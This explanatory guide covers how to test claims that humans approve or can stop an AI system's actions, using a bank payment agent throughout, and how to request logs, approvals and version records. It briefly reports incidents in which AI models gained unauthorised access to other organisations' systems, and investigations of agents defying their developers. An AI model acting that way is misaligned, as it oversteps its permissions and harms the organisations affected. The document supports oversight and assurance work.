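# What to ask for before relying on a claim that a human controls an AI system

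## What a claim of human control says and what counts as evidence for it

A human-control claim is a statement that a person approves what an AI system does, or can reject or stop it. Organisations make these claims in AI policies, contracts, risk assessments and replies to customers. Boards, regulators and customers then rely on them. Anyone checking a claim has to work largely from records, because the decisions have already been made and usually only the person who made them was there. The most important records are timestamps, the information on the person's screen, the version of the system that was running, and the documents that give named people the right to approve, reject or stop what the system does.

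Much of this material is in logs. A log is a file in which a program records the events its programmers chose to include, normally with the time of each. If they did not choose to include rejections, the log contains none, however many there were. The organisation that supplies an AI system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer) often both keep logs of it. Suppose a bank buys a payment agent (software that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement) from a software company. The bank, as deployer, knows who was working in its payments team on a given afternoon, but the software company, as provider, may be the only one that knows which model was running.

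### What "a person approves every payment" leaves out

Suppose the bank states that "a person approves every payment" its agent makes. This leaves open who the person is, which payments count, when the person approves them, what information they have, and what power they have to refuse.

"A person" could be a senior payments officer or a contractor in his first week. "Every payment" may mean every payment the agent makes or every payment it places in a queue for approval, and the two totals can differ greatly. Current guidance for banks, which is not binding, favors approval based on risk over universal approval. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, tied human oversight to the risk and autonomy of each use of AI in a consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The draft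 practices included human approval for high-risk actions such as transactions above certain thresholds, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). The final version of October 2026 asked firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. A bank that requires approval only above, say, 10,000 euros has a sensible control, but it cannot truthfully claim that a person approves every payment the agent makes.

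The time of approval matters because a review the next morning can't stop a payment that went out at noon. The approver's information may include the invoice, the contract and the payee's history, or only a name and an amount. Even with a "reject" button, the person may not be able to refuse in practice, because the agent may submit the payment again or her manager may count rejections against her.

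An essay on Mondaq, a site that carries articles by lawyers, makes the same complaint about a stock sentence in AI policies and contracts, "AI generated outputs shall be subject to human review". Even if the sentence is accurate, a reader does not learn from it how much time the reviewer has, whether she understands the system's limits, or whether she can reject an output without penalty. With an AI agent, a person who approves an objective at the start ("settle this month's supplier invoices") has not necessarily approved the data the agent consults, the tools it uses or the transactions it carries out.

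### Approval, supervision and review afterwards

Organisations use "human control" to describe three different arrangements, which can be illustrated with an AI agent that makes payments. Under approval before an action, the agent prepares a payment, but the money moves only once a person agrees. Under supervision, the agent pays on its own while a person watches and can stop a payment or the whole system. Under review afterwards, a person checks some or all of the payments the agent has made and tries to correct the bad ones. Approval can prevent a wrong payment, and so can supervision if the person can keep up with the agent. Review afterwards can only find the wrong payment and limit the damage.

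The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, made similar distinctions in its *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* of May 2026. It sorted human involvement into four categories, which a law-firm bulletin on Mondaq describes. The table below paraphrases IOSCO's categories and definitions. The evidence in the last column follows from them but is not part of the toolkit's classification.

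| IOSCO category | When the AI system acts | Evidence to ask for first |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-control | Never alone; a person uses its output or ignores it | Permission settings that prevent the system from acting, and the person's own instruction |
| Human-in-the-loop | Only if a person approves | An approval for each action, with a time earlier than the action |
| Human-on-the-loop | Unless a person disapproves | Staff rosters, alerts on the person's screen, the time allowed for an objection, and a test of the stop function |
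| Human-out-of-the-loop | Without human involvement | Whatever later review took place, how the reviewer chose the cases, and any corrections |

The first two categories are both forms of approval before an action, and human-on-the-loop corresponds to supervision. Review afterwards has no separate row. By these definitions, a bank that only checks yesterday's payments, however carefully, runs a human-out-of-the-loop system, because nobody is involved at the moment of payment. That label is accurate for any claim about who decides whether a payment goes out, though many organisations would resist it.

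The arrangements also differ in what a gap in the records means. If a person must approve each payment, a payment with no recorded approval means that either the bank lost the record or the money went out without consent. If a person only supervises, the bank could see ten thousand payments without an objection whether an attentive supervisor found nothing wrong or nobody was watching. Evidence of supervision therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as records showing that someone was logged in and that alerts reached the screen. The supervisor also needs time to object, and two seconds between an alert and the payment is hardly enough. TechCentral reports the FSB's concern that agents could stray from a firm's intentions before staff notice or can step in.

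Review afterwards produces records such as lists of checked payments and refunds. Even excellent records of this kind cannot support a claim that a person *approves* anything. One bank may use all three arrangements at once, with approval for large payments, supervision for medium ones and a monthly sample of the rest, so evidence for one band of payments should never be used as evidence for another.

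### Designed, installed and operated

Auditors call any procedure meant to prevent or catch an error a control, and they have long asked about three things separately. The first is its design, which is whether it would work if competent people with the necessary authority followed it. The second is its implementation, which is whether it is installed in the real workflow. The third is its operation, or operating effectiveness, which is whether it worked on real cases over the period in question.

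The bank's approval rule can fail at any of these points. The design fails if the rule sends payments to a clerk who has no way of knowing what the bank owes. The installation fails if the written policy requires approval but the software automatically approves any payment that has waited an hour. The Mondaq essay gives a similar case, in which a policy requires approval but the workflow makes approval in effect automatic. A well-designed, properly installed control still fails in operation if the approver clicks "yes" to everything during a busy week.

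Evidence for one level does not carry over to the next. A policy document is evidence of a control's design. Configuration files are evidence of its installation, and so is a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction through the company's systems using the same documents and technology as the staff. A walkthrough in June can establish that the gate exists at that time, but the auditor needs records from March to establish what happened that month.

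### What a sign-off is worth

The most useful official text on this point is a 2013 alert for auditors, *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies. The PCAOB issued it after its inspectors had repeatedly found weak audits of companies' internal controls. In the 2010 inspections, 46 of 309 audits lacked sufficient evidence for the auditor's opinion on those controls. Auditors often tested management review controls too lightly. In these reviews, a manager compares recorded figures with expected ones and investigates large differences. PCAOB staff wrote that checking for a sign-off on a review "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness".

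The alert also gives an example of a proper test. Each of four branches has a controller who compares monthly expenses with the previous year and the forecast, investigates differences above a set threshold, and discusses them with the chief financial officer. For selected months, the auditor obtains the information the controller used, finds out what steps he took, repeats the analysis, and compares the results. The auditor also inspects what the chief financial officer received, and observes some of the meetings or reads summaries of them. Very little of this testing relies on the signature. At the bank, an assessor using the same method would select some approved payments, obtain what the approver had in front of her, judge each payment independently, and see where the two judgements differ.

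Two further cautions in the alert apply almost word for word to AI. First, an auditor must not infer that a control works merely because no errors turned up. A year without a wrong payment may mean that the agent made no mistakes, which doesn't show whether the approver would have caught one. Second, when a reviewer relies on a computer-generated report, the auditor must also test the controls over the report's accuracy and completeness. Inspectors had found audit firms that never tested the logic of the queries behind such reports. The problem is worse when a person approves an agent's payments from a summary that the same agent wrote.

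The alert is staff guidance on financial reporting and sets no rule, but its reasoning has held up in that field. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US body for the auditing profession, repeated the sentence about sign-offs and added that asking management is not enough on its own. Its *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (2020) studies the difficulties managers have in designing, carrying out and documenting such reviews.

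The same reasoning applies to AI because the situation is much the same, with someone looking at figures from a computer and recording that she is satisfied. There is also a reason to apply it more strictly to AI. IOSCO's toolkit, as quoted in the Mondaq bulletin, warns that human overseers may be prone to automation bias, the habit of accepting what a machine proposes. In practice, though, the better evidence an auditor would look for may never have been created, because a monthly review tends to leave working papers and minutes, while an approver who handles hundreds of payments a day may leave only clicks.

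A sign-off still has some value because it ties an approval to a user account and a time, and a missing one is informative. But a sign-off is not enough to show that a person exercised judgement.

### Four kinds of record

PCAOB staff's list of what an auditor should examine in a management review includes the reviewer's authority, whether the review happens often enough to catch an error before it does harm, and the information used. Three of the four kinds of record below cover those items. The fourth, version state, matters more for AI than for a monthly expense review.

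**Timestamps** record when the agent proposed the payment, when the case appeared on the screen, when the person decided and when the money moved. They show whether the decision came before the action and how long the person had to make it, but not what she did in that time. If she approved the payment forty seconds after the case appeared, she could have spent those seconds reading it carefully or talking on the phone about something else.

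**Displayed information** is what the person's screen or other interface presented when she made the decision. A record of it is evidence of what she could have known. If the payee's bank account had changed the day before and the screen gave only the payee's name, she could not have spotted the fraud, however diligent she was. The record is not evidence that the information was true, because even a perfect copy of the screen would reproduce a wrong account balance.

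**Version state** is the exact model, instructions, tools, settings, approval rules and interface in use at a given moment. An assessor needs it to establish which system the person was controlling, and whether it was the one the bank had tested and described. The FSB's final report, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), says that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. Someone can also change a setting, for example by raising an approval threshold. Version state cannot show why the system proposed a particular payment, because even with the whole configuration, an assessor may be unable to explain an individual output of a generative model.

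**Delegated rights** are the authority to approve, reject or stop, given to a named person or role, with limits and dates. Records of these rights show whether the person who clicked was entitled to do so, for that amount and on that day, but not whether she was free to use her authority. The Mondaq essay describes a reviewer who can technically reject an output but has several hundred items to clear before the end of the day. Her rights on paper are the same as those of a colleague who has ten items to clear.

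### Who asks, and what for

An assurance team, whether from the bank or outside it, tests whether the control worked over a period, such as January to June. It draws a selection of payments from those months and looks at how often the control failed. The PCAOB alert also warns such teams that inspectors had found auditors who tested highly subjective controls three to six months before the year's end and then only asked whether anything had changed. With an AI system, a lot can change in three months, and the staff who are asked may not know that the provider has replaced the model.

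A regulator tests whether the bank does what a rule or licence demands, which is a different question from whether the bank's own statement is true. A bank that approves only large payments may satisfy the rule and still have misled its customers, and a bank that keeps its promise may still break the rule. What the law accepts as human involvement varies. IOSCO wrote its toolkit for regulators. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes the tools as non-binding, with four areas of focus that include recordkeeping and reporting. The suggested ways of gathering information range from surveys to document requests and on-site inspections. On records, XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026) mentions inventories of AI systems and logs of AI-generated outcomes. These are useful, but a log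 of what the agent produced doesn't show what a person decided about it, so a regulator who asks only for that log may receive a complete file with no evidence of human involvement.

An incident investigator reconstructs one event. If a payment of 240,000 euros went to the wrong account on 14 March, she needs everything about that payment: the proposal, the screen, the click, the configuration and the approver's limit. She also needs the payments just before and after it, in case the approver was approving a whole batch without examining it. Knowing that the bank's staff approved 99.8 per cent of payments properly that quarter does not help her, and a random sample would almost certainly miss that payment. Proof that someone examined and approved it does not establish that anyone examined the next one.

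## Rewriting the claim as propositions that records can settle

An assessor first rewrites the claim to specify which payments count and what qualifies as an approval. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) adapts a method for this from assurance engagements, in which an accountant or similar professional checks an organisation's statement against agreed criteria. Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for that work, the professional asks before accepting the job whether the criteria are suitable and whether the evidence is obtainable. The paper applies the same questions to a single statement about an AI agent.

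### Four things to fix first

By their definition, a claim is auditable once it specifies:

- the policy that the actions have to meet, and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which must be obtainable, and the writer of each
- the decision rule, which lays down which records lead to which verdict

"Our agent is safe" specifies none of the items on the list. "A person approves every payment" specifies a kind of action but no period or policy. If the bank raised its approval threshold in April, nobody could tell whether the claim refers to the old rule or the new one. The list includes the writer of each record because an assessor's trust in a record should depend on who wrote it and who could have changed it.

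The decision rule has to be set at the start because people are bad at setting a standard once they know who will fail it. A team that finds forty internal transfers without approval, after weeks of friendly cooperation with the bank, will be tempted to class them as technical exceptions. That is much harder if both sides have already agreed that internal transfers count as payments.

The method leaves out parts of a professional engagement, including sampling and materiality (how large an error must be before it matters). An unapproved payment of 3 euros therefore contradicts "every payment" as much as one of 240,000 euros does, so the assessor has to tell the reader how large the payment was.

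### Three verdicts, and why one exception is enough

The verdict is *contradicted* when the records show that an action covered by the claim broke the policy. If the breach is an absence, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain the approval must be complete for the relevant period, since the bank may only have lost the entry. The verdict is *supported* when there is evidence that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and each of those actions met the policy. Otherwise the verdict is *undecidable*, and the assessor names the record that would have settled it.

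Suppose the bank's agent made 20,000 payments. One payment proven to lack approval is enough to disprove the claim that every payment was approved. Supporting the claim requires evidence of approval for all 20,000, because even a single unverified payment could be the exception. It also requires evidence that the agent made no other payments.

Zhao and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. An agent's log for one month might list three approved payments. The agent may have made only those three, or it may have made a fourth without approval that the log omits. An assessor who has only the log can't tell which happened. If her rule returns "supported", it is wrong in the second case, and if it returns "contradicted", it is wrong in the first. Only "undecidable" avoids an error in both. To tell the two cases apart, she needs a record that neither the agent nor its operators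 write.

To assess a claim about many actions, the assessor has to show that she has found all of them. She does not have to do this when judging a single action. *Auditable Agents* (2026), an earlier framework by Nian, Yuan and colleagues, including Zhao, covers that simpler case, in which the question is whether one action complied with a policy or violated it. A missing field can make that question undecidable too.

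### The external-email example

The paper's worked example is a firm whose agent reads the documents in one folder, summarises them and emails them to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The rewritten claim is that, from 1 to 31 March 2026, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm met version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a grant before the email goes out. A grant is a permission that the firm's authorization server issues, and here it must name the recipient and identify the attachment. The assessor has three records to compare: the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway that all external email must pass through.

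Zhao and colleagues then vary the evidence. The claim is undecidable from the agent's configuration alone, because the configuration includes an approval step but contains no emails. All three logs agree about one email: the server recorded the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and attachment. That email complied, though the claim about March still depends on all the others. Another email went to a press address after someone confirmed it in the agent's chat window, but the server's log contains no grant for it. If that log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim, because a confirmation is not a grant under P-7.

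The records can't settle the status of two more emails. One has no matching grant, but the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration, so a grant may have existed. It would be wrong to report a violation, but the lost log should be reported as a separate finding. The other email appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's log, even though the agent's log has a valid signature. The agent's email account is shared, so a person may have sent it.

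The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It excludes emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a batch of documents, so a "supported" verdict would not establish that a person approves *every* external email. A "contradicted" verdict also needs care. A user apparently confirmed the email to the press address, which many people would call approval, but that confirmation does not meet P-7's stricter definition. The worksheet in the paper keeps the original wording next to the rewritten claim, and an assessor should do the same so that readers can see which one the verdict is about.

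Zhao and colleagues constructed all these records for teaching and ran no agent, and they say they did not test the method. They suggest a test that would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete some fields or whole logs, and then count the correct verdicts, the false accusations and the time each check takes. Until someone runs it, there is a sound logical argument for the verdicts but no evidence on whether two assessors with the same files would agree, or how long they would need. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a later paper on what decision records must preserve, relies on the result about records that the audited party writes itself, but that does not test the method.

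### Where to find criteria when the claim is vague

Many organisations promise "meaningful human oversight" but have no policy that defines it. An assessor then has to find criteria elsewhere. Legal texts are a good source because regulators have already had to decide what human involvement consists of.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as Zhao and colleagues summarise it, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias. Under the text the EU adopted in 2024, they must also be able to override the system's output and interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. Whether an AI agent is high-risk depends on its use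 or on the product it is part of, so many payment agents will fall outside these duties.

In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published a draft of *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) on 31 March 2026. ADM stands for automated decision-making, and the draft explains when a decision about a person counts as "solely" automated. It does so if no human involvement was meaningful. To be meaningfully involved, a person should:

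- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors

The ICO wants this for every decision about a person, before the organisation applies the decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because they would leave some decisions unchecked. The draft also tells organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved, which an assessor can ask for.

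The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions was still in draft in mid-November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026), and the ICO's list of planned guidance gave winter 2026 for publication. DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) reports that a new body, the Information Commission, took over the regulator's functions on 30 September. The new body still uses the old initials, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a 13 November report on online advertising, described the guidance as forthcoming. Anyone who takes criteria from the draft should cite it by date, because the wording may change.

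California's test is shorter and is already part of the *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), which the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) issues and enforces. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, review and analyse that output along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any of these is missing, the technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions must comply with the rules on it from 1 January 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

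In both places, a company that claims human involvement is often also claiming that the rules on automated decisions do not apply to it. That gives it a reason to make a cursory review sound more thorough than it was. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The table below restates the legal elements as propositions, using the example of a bank whose system recommends whether to grant a loan. The propositions are suggestions and don't appear in any of the three legal texts.

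| Legal element | Source | Proposition |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer understands the system and its limitations | Article 14, ICO, CPPA | Before her first case, the reviewer passed a course on reading this system's output and on its known errors |
| The overseer stays aware of automation bias | Article 14 | The course covered automation bias, and the reviewer repeated it as often as bank policy requires |
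| The reviewer considers the output and other relevant information | ICO, CPPA | In each case the reviewer opened the recommendation and the applicant's file before she decided |
| The reviewer has authority to change the decision | Article 14, ICO, CPPA | On the day of each decision, the reviewer's role and her user account both allowed her to reverse the recommendation |
| The review can still affect the outcome | ICO | In each case the reviewer decided before the bank told the applicant |
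| Every decision receives a review | ICO | Every loan decision in the period has a named reviewer |
| A person can interrupt the system | Article 14 | When an authorised person gave a stop command, the system issued no further recommendations |

Several of these rows replace the original claim with a weaker one. A certificate shows that the reviewer passed a course, but not that they understand the system. Similarly, a reviewer can open a file without analysing it. The assessor should note the gap next to each affected proposition, or readers will assume that a certified reviewer understands the system.

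The UK and California tests also cover only significant decisions about people. A bank does not normally make such a decision when it pays a supplier's invoice. It may make one when its system freezes a customer's account on suspicion of fraud. The ICO gives this as an example, and California's definition of financial services includes "transmitting or exchanging funds". An assessor can still use the criteria for supplier payments if she makes clear that failing to meet them is not a breach of the law.

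### A payment claim as seven propositions

Suppose the bank makes a longer claim: "A person approves every payment our agent makes and can stop it at any time." The assessor and the bank agree that the claim covers all payments the agent made from 1 January to 30 June 2026. They also agree that the assessor will judge it against its own wording and the version of the bank's payment policy in force on each day. The policy requires a review of at least three minutes.

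| | Proposition | Record to request | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every payment has an approval | The list of payments from the bank's payment system, and the approval log | A payment without an approval, where the approval log is complete for the relevant period |
| 2 | The approval came before the payment, from someone entitled to give it | The times of approval and payment, and the register of who could approve what, up to which amount and between which dates | An approval later than the payment, or from someone whose role, limit or dates did not cover it |
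| 3 | The approver's screen showed the payee, the amount and the bank account | A saved copy of the screen, or the data sent to it together with the version of the interface | A screen that lacked one of the three, or showed a different account from the one that received the money |
| 4 | The review lasted at least three minutes | The time the payment opened on the screen and the time of the decision | An approval less than three minutes after the payment opened |
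| 5 | The version in force sent every payment for approval | The history of the agent's settings and approval rules, and the list of payments that entered the approval queue | A payment that never entered the queue, for example because a setting exempted small amounts |
| 6 | Rejections held | The log of rejections, and later payments to the same payee or for the same invoice | A payment that went out after a rejection without a new approval |
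| 7 | A stop command halts payments | The log of stop commands, the payments that followed each one, and the result of a test | A payment that the agent sent after the agreed time for the stop to take effect |

Propositions 1 and 5 differ because a payment can have an approval on record even though the software never required one. A clerk may have noticed at the end of the month that the approval was missing and added it. The approval log would then look complete even though the bank's software was letting payments through without approval.

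The three-minute minimum comes from the bank's policy, and the public statement doesn't include one. An approval after two minutes contradicts proposition 4 and shows that someone broke the policy, but it doesn't show that nobody approved the payment. Readers of the result need to know whether the bank broke its policy or its public promise.

If nobody rejected a payment in six months, "every rejection held" is true only because there were no rejections. The decision rule, set in advance, should treat proposition 6 as undecidable for a period without rejections unless the assessor obtains a test.

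The same applies to the stop command. "Can stop it" describes an ability, which the bank may have had for six months without using. The assessor and the bank also have to agree on what counts as halting. For example, they might allow sixty seconds and exclude payments that left the bank before the command. The claim also includes "at any time", and a successful test at eleven on a Tuesday morning is weak evidence that the bank could stop the agent on Sunday night, when the only person with permission to do so may be asleep.

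Zhao and colleagues advise buyers to ask who writes each record that the supplier may hold, such as the history of the agent's settings, and whether the buyer or an auditor it appoints can obtain it. The ICO similarly says that companies in online advertising need evidence from their suppliers and should not rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. A proposition that depends on a record nobody can obtain should be rewritten before the work starts.

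### Does this invite box-ticking?

One objection is that splitting a claim into seven parts replaces a question about judgement with a checklist, which the bank will learn to satisfy. Approvers will leave each payment open for three minutes while they do something else, the screens will show the three required items, and the assessor will tick seven boxes without asking whether anyone would have caught a fraudulent invoice.

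A checklist becomes a formality when its items require only that something exists, such as a policy, a log or an approval button, because the organisation can produce the thing and pass. The propositions in the table are about what happened to particular payments, and the decision rule for each includes a result that would contradict it, so the firm can fail. In the email example, the firm had a confirmation, which is the kind of evidence that satisfies a tick-box review, but the verdict was still "contradicted". If the bank agreed to the rule before anyone opened the logs, it also can't soften the rule afterwards.

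This answers only part of the objection. A rule that can fail is still a poor one if it measures the wrong thing, and three minutes of elapsed time is a crude measure of attention. Zhao and colleagues themselves list what the approver understood among the things that records cannot show for a claim of this kind. The bank may also propose only propositions it knows it can pass. The assessor should therefore break down the bank's sentence herself, word by word, and send the resulting list of propositions to someone who plans to rely on the claim, such as a customer, to ask what is missing.

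## Writing the request: scope, preservation, powers and sample size

Once the assessor has a list of propositions, she knows which records to request. If she asks only for "evidence of human oversight", the bank will probably send its AI policy, a few training certificates and a screenshot of the approval button. An evidence request therefore has to be a written demand that specifies the records she needs and the system, period and set of actions they must cover.

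### The parts of a request, in order

The assessor should ask for preservation first, because many programs delete old logs automatically. The AI Act sets a minimum retention period of six months for high-risk systems, and *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) builds that minimum into a program that looks for gaps in companies' compliance. Suppose the bank keeps its approval logs for six months, and the assessor writes on 1 September 2026 about payments from January to June. The logs for January and February are already gone, and another day of March's logs is deleted with every day of negotiation. She should send a preservation notice on the day she decides to examine the claim, even if she and the bank are still arguing about its wording. The notice should go to the software company as well as the bank. It should cover migrations and upgrades as well as deletion, since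 the log that would have settled one case in the email example was lost in a storage migration.

Next she names the system, the actions and the period. "The payment agent" is too vague if the bank runs a test copy alongside the live one. "Payments" should include failed, cancelled and reversed ones. The period needs a time zone, and for some records she also needs to ask what was in place when the period began. If nobody changed the agent's settings until April, a list of changes from January to June won't tell her what the settings were in January.

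She then asks for original exports, meaning files as the system produces them, before anyone filters or summarises them. Each export needs a definition of its fields. A field called "approved_at" might hold the time the person clicked, the time the server received the click, or the time an overnight job copied the entry. Without the definition, she can't tell whether the approval came before the payment.

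An assessor who accepts a summary of what the bank's own search found also accepts any mistakes in that search. In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with outside researchers, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

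Written answers to a questionnaire are weaker still. Driouich and colleagues point out that two systems can receive similar answers but have quite different faults. Their program treats a "yes" as doubtful if the accompanying note contains a word such as "partially" or "roadmap". They tested the program on only 41 questionnaire items from nine systems, but their warning about answers is sound without the test. Explanations written after the event deserve the same caution. In a 2020 decision discussed in *Record Sufficiency*, the US Supreme Court allowed a government agency to elaborate on the reasons it gave at the time, but not to supply new ones. An assessor can adopt the same rule and file later explanations separately, with their dates.

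For each record, the bank should name the writer and anyone who can edit or delete entries. It should also list the gaps it knows about, such as outages, lost files and events the software never logs. A gap the bank declares at the start is much less suspicious than one the assessor finds later.

The request ends with a deadline, or preferably several, since the bank can stop deletion in a day but may need weeks to export six months of logs. For comparison, a European Commission information request to the provider of a general-purpose AI model must specify its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline and the possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. An assurance team can't fine the bank, but it can warn that a missing record may make the verdict "undecidable".

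A short request for the bank's payment claim might read as follows.

> We request the records of human control over the live payment agent for every payment it created from 1 January to 30 June 2026 (Central European Time), including failed, cancelled and reversed payments. Please keep all the records listed below, suspend any automatic deletion today, and confirm by the end of tomorrow that you have done both. Please export, in their original format and with a definition of every field, the list of payments from the payment system; the logs of approvals, rejections and stop commands; the data sent to the approver's screen, and the interface version; the model, instructions, tools, settings and approval rules in force on 1 January, and every later change; and the register of who could approve, reject or stop payments, with limits and dates. For each export, name the person, program or organisation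 that wrote the records, and everyone who could change them. List every gap you know of, and if a record does not exist, tell us and do not create a substitute. Mark anything you withhold or redact, and give the reason. Send the complete file for the largest payment of 14 March within 72 hours, and everything else within 20 working days.

### Three existing lists and what they leave out

An assessor can start from existing work. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* in May 2026. In March 2026, Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on governance at a technology company, proposed a "proof drill" in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*. In a proof drill, staff from several departments rebuild one recent case from records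 within a set time. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has proposed how outside researchers could investigate AI agents that defy their developers' intentions. The proposal appears in METR's *Updates* under 28 July 2026, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access it calls for.

| List | What it covers | What the assessor has to add |
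|---|---|---|
| EDPS checklist | Decision logs, recorded overrides, authority to stop the system, workload, reaction times, planted errors | A period, a set of actions, the writer of each record, the version in force for each decision, a deadline |
| Proof drill | For one case, the input, output, human edits, system in force, sources of key inputs, checks and named owner | The approver's screen, the limits and dates of her authority, all the other cases |
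| METR's list | Running the models involved, full transcripts or environments, staff interviews, searches of training data | What the staff saw, and who had the right to approve, reject or stop |

The EDPS describes its checklist as a self-assessment tool and warns that it is not designed for formal compliance assessment. A ticked box is only the organisation's own statement, so the assessor should ask for the records behind it. For example, one item is that the organisation measures operators' average reaction time. The assessor needs the individual times, because an acceptable average can hide very quick approvals. A bank's average would be four minutes if half its approvals took ten seconds and the other half took seven minutes and fifty seconds.

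The proof drill, which asks a firm to produce the record behind a decision, gets closer to real evidence. Bouzoukas imagines a firm that uses AI to rank customer complaints and has to explain why one safety complaint received a low priority. The firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no dated record linking the complaint, the system's output, any human review and the final decision. He suggests 72 hours as a starting point for producing the record in some workflows, with the time depending on risk. In his view, failure to produce it is a sign of a weak control that the firm should fix and test again, not proof of wrongdoing.

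The assessor should choose the payment for the drill, as in the model request, because a bank that runs its own drills can pick one with a tidy file. Even if the assessor chooses, a complete file shows only that the bank can reconstruct that one payment. The drill is most useful as a trial run, because it exposes missing fields and unclear definitions before the bank exports records of thousands of payments.

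METR designed its list to find out why an AI agent misbehaved and whether its training encouraged the misbehavior. An investigator who wants to know why the agent sent 240,000 euros to the wrong account could use most of the list, but it is less helpful for finding out whether the approver had the authority and information to refuse. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. A narrower investigation is sensible for a payment too, since the approval log and the screen data may settle the main question in a day.

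### What compels an answer

Whether the bank has to answer depends on who is asking. The table describes the main powers, based on the AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024 and the dates the EU set in 2026. Anyone who quotes an article should check the current wording, for example in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), where the law firm marks the amendments.

| Source of the power | Who can use it | What it reaches | When it applies |
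|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Nobody directly, because these are duties to create and keep logs | Automatic logs of high-risk systems, for at least six months, held by the provider or deployer that controls them | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| AI Act, Article 21 | A competent authority that gives its reasons | The provider's compliance documents and the logs it controls | The same dates |
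| AI Act, Article 74 | Market surveillance authorities | The provider's documentation and its training and test data, and source code under strict conditions | In practice the same dates, when the duties to be checked begin |
| AI Act, Article 91 | The European Commission | Documents and information from providers of general-purpose AI models | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Audit clause in a contract | The customer, or an auditor if the contract allows it | The records and premises listed in the contract | As the contract provides |
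| Voluntary access | Evaluators the company invites | Whatever the company agrees to | As long as the company agrees |

The duties to keep logs have two weaknesses for this purpose. First, companies have to keep only the logs under their control, so if a regulator writes only to the bank, the bank may truthfully answer that the software company has the record. Second, as Zhao and colleagues observe, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording but does not specify which records settle a given claim. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, where the log must identify the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, a provider may be able to comply with a log that contains the system's recommendations and nothing about the person who accepted them.

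The Commission's AI Office has already used Article 91, but for other questions. It sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI models. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests was about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. None of this applies to the bank's payments team, because the requests go to the companies that provide the models.

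In the United States, Illinois SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers, but only from 2028. An assessor who needs records from 2026 will therefore usually depend on a contract. She should read the audit clause closely, because a right to "inspect controls" may not include a right to copy logs. The bank's contract with the software company may also not bind the developer whose model that company uses. The bank should deal with both problems before it signs, while the software company still wants the sale.

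Voluntary access can go deeper than any of these powers, but the company can narrow it. Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It also gave up the right to block METR's assessments. OpenAI announced four outside assessors in November 2026, on tighter terms that vary by assessor. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI will choose which of its employees one assessor, Apollo Research, can interview, and another, Transluce, has access only to models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

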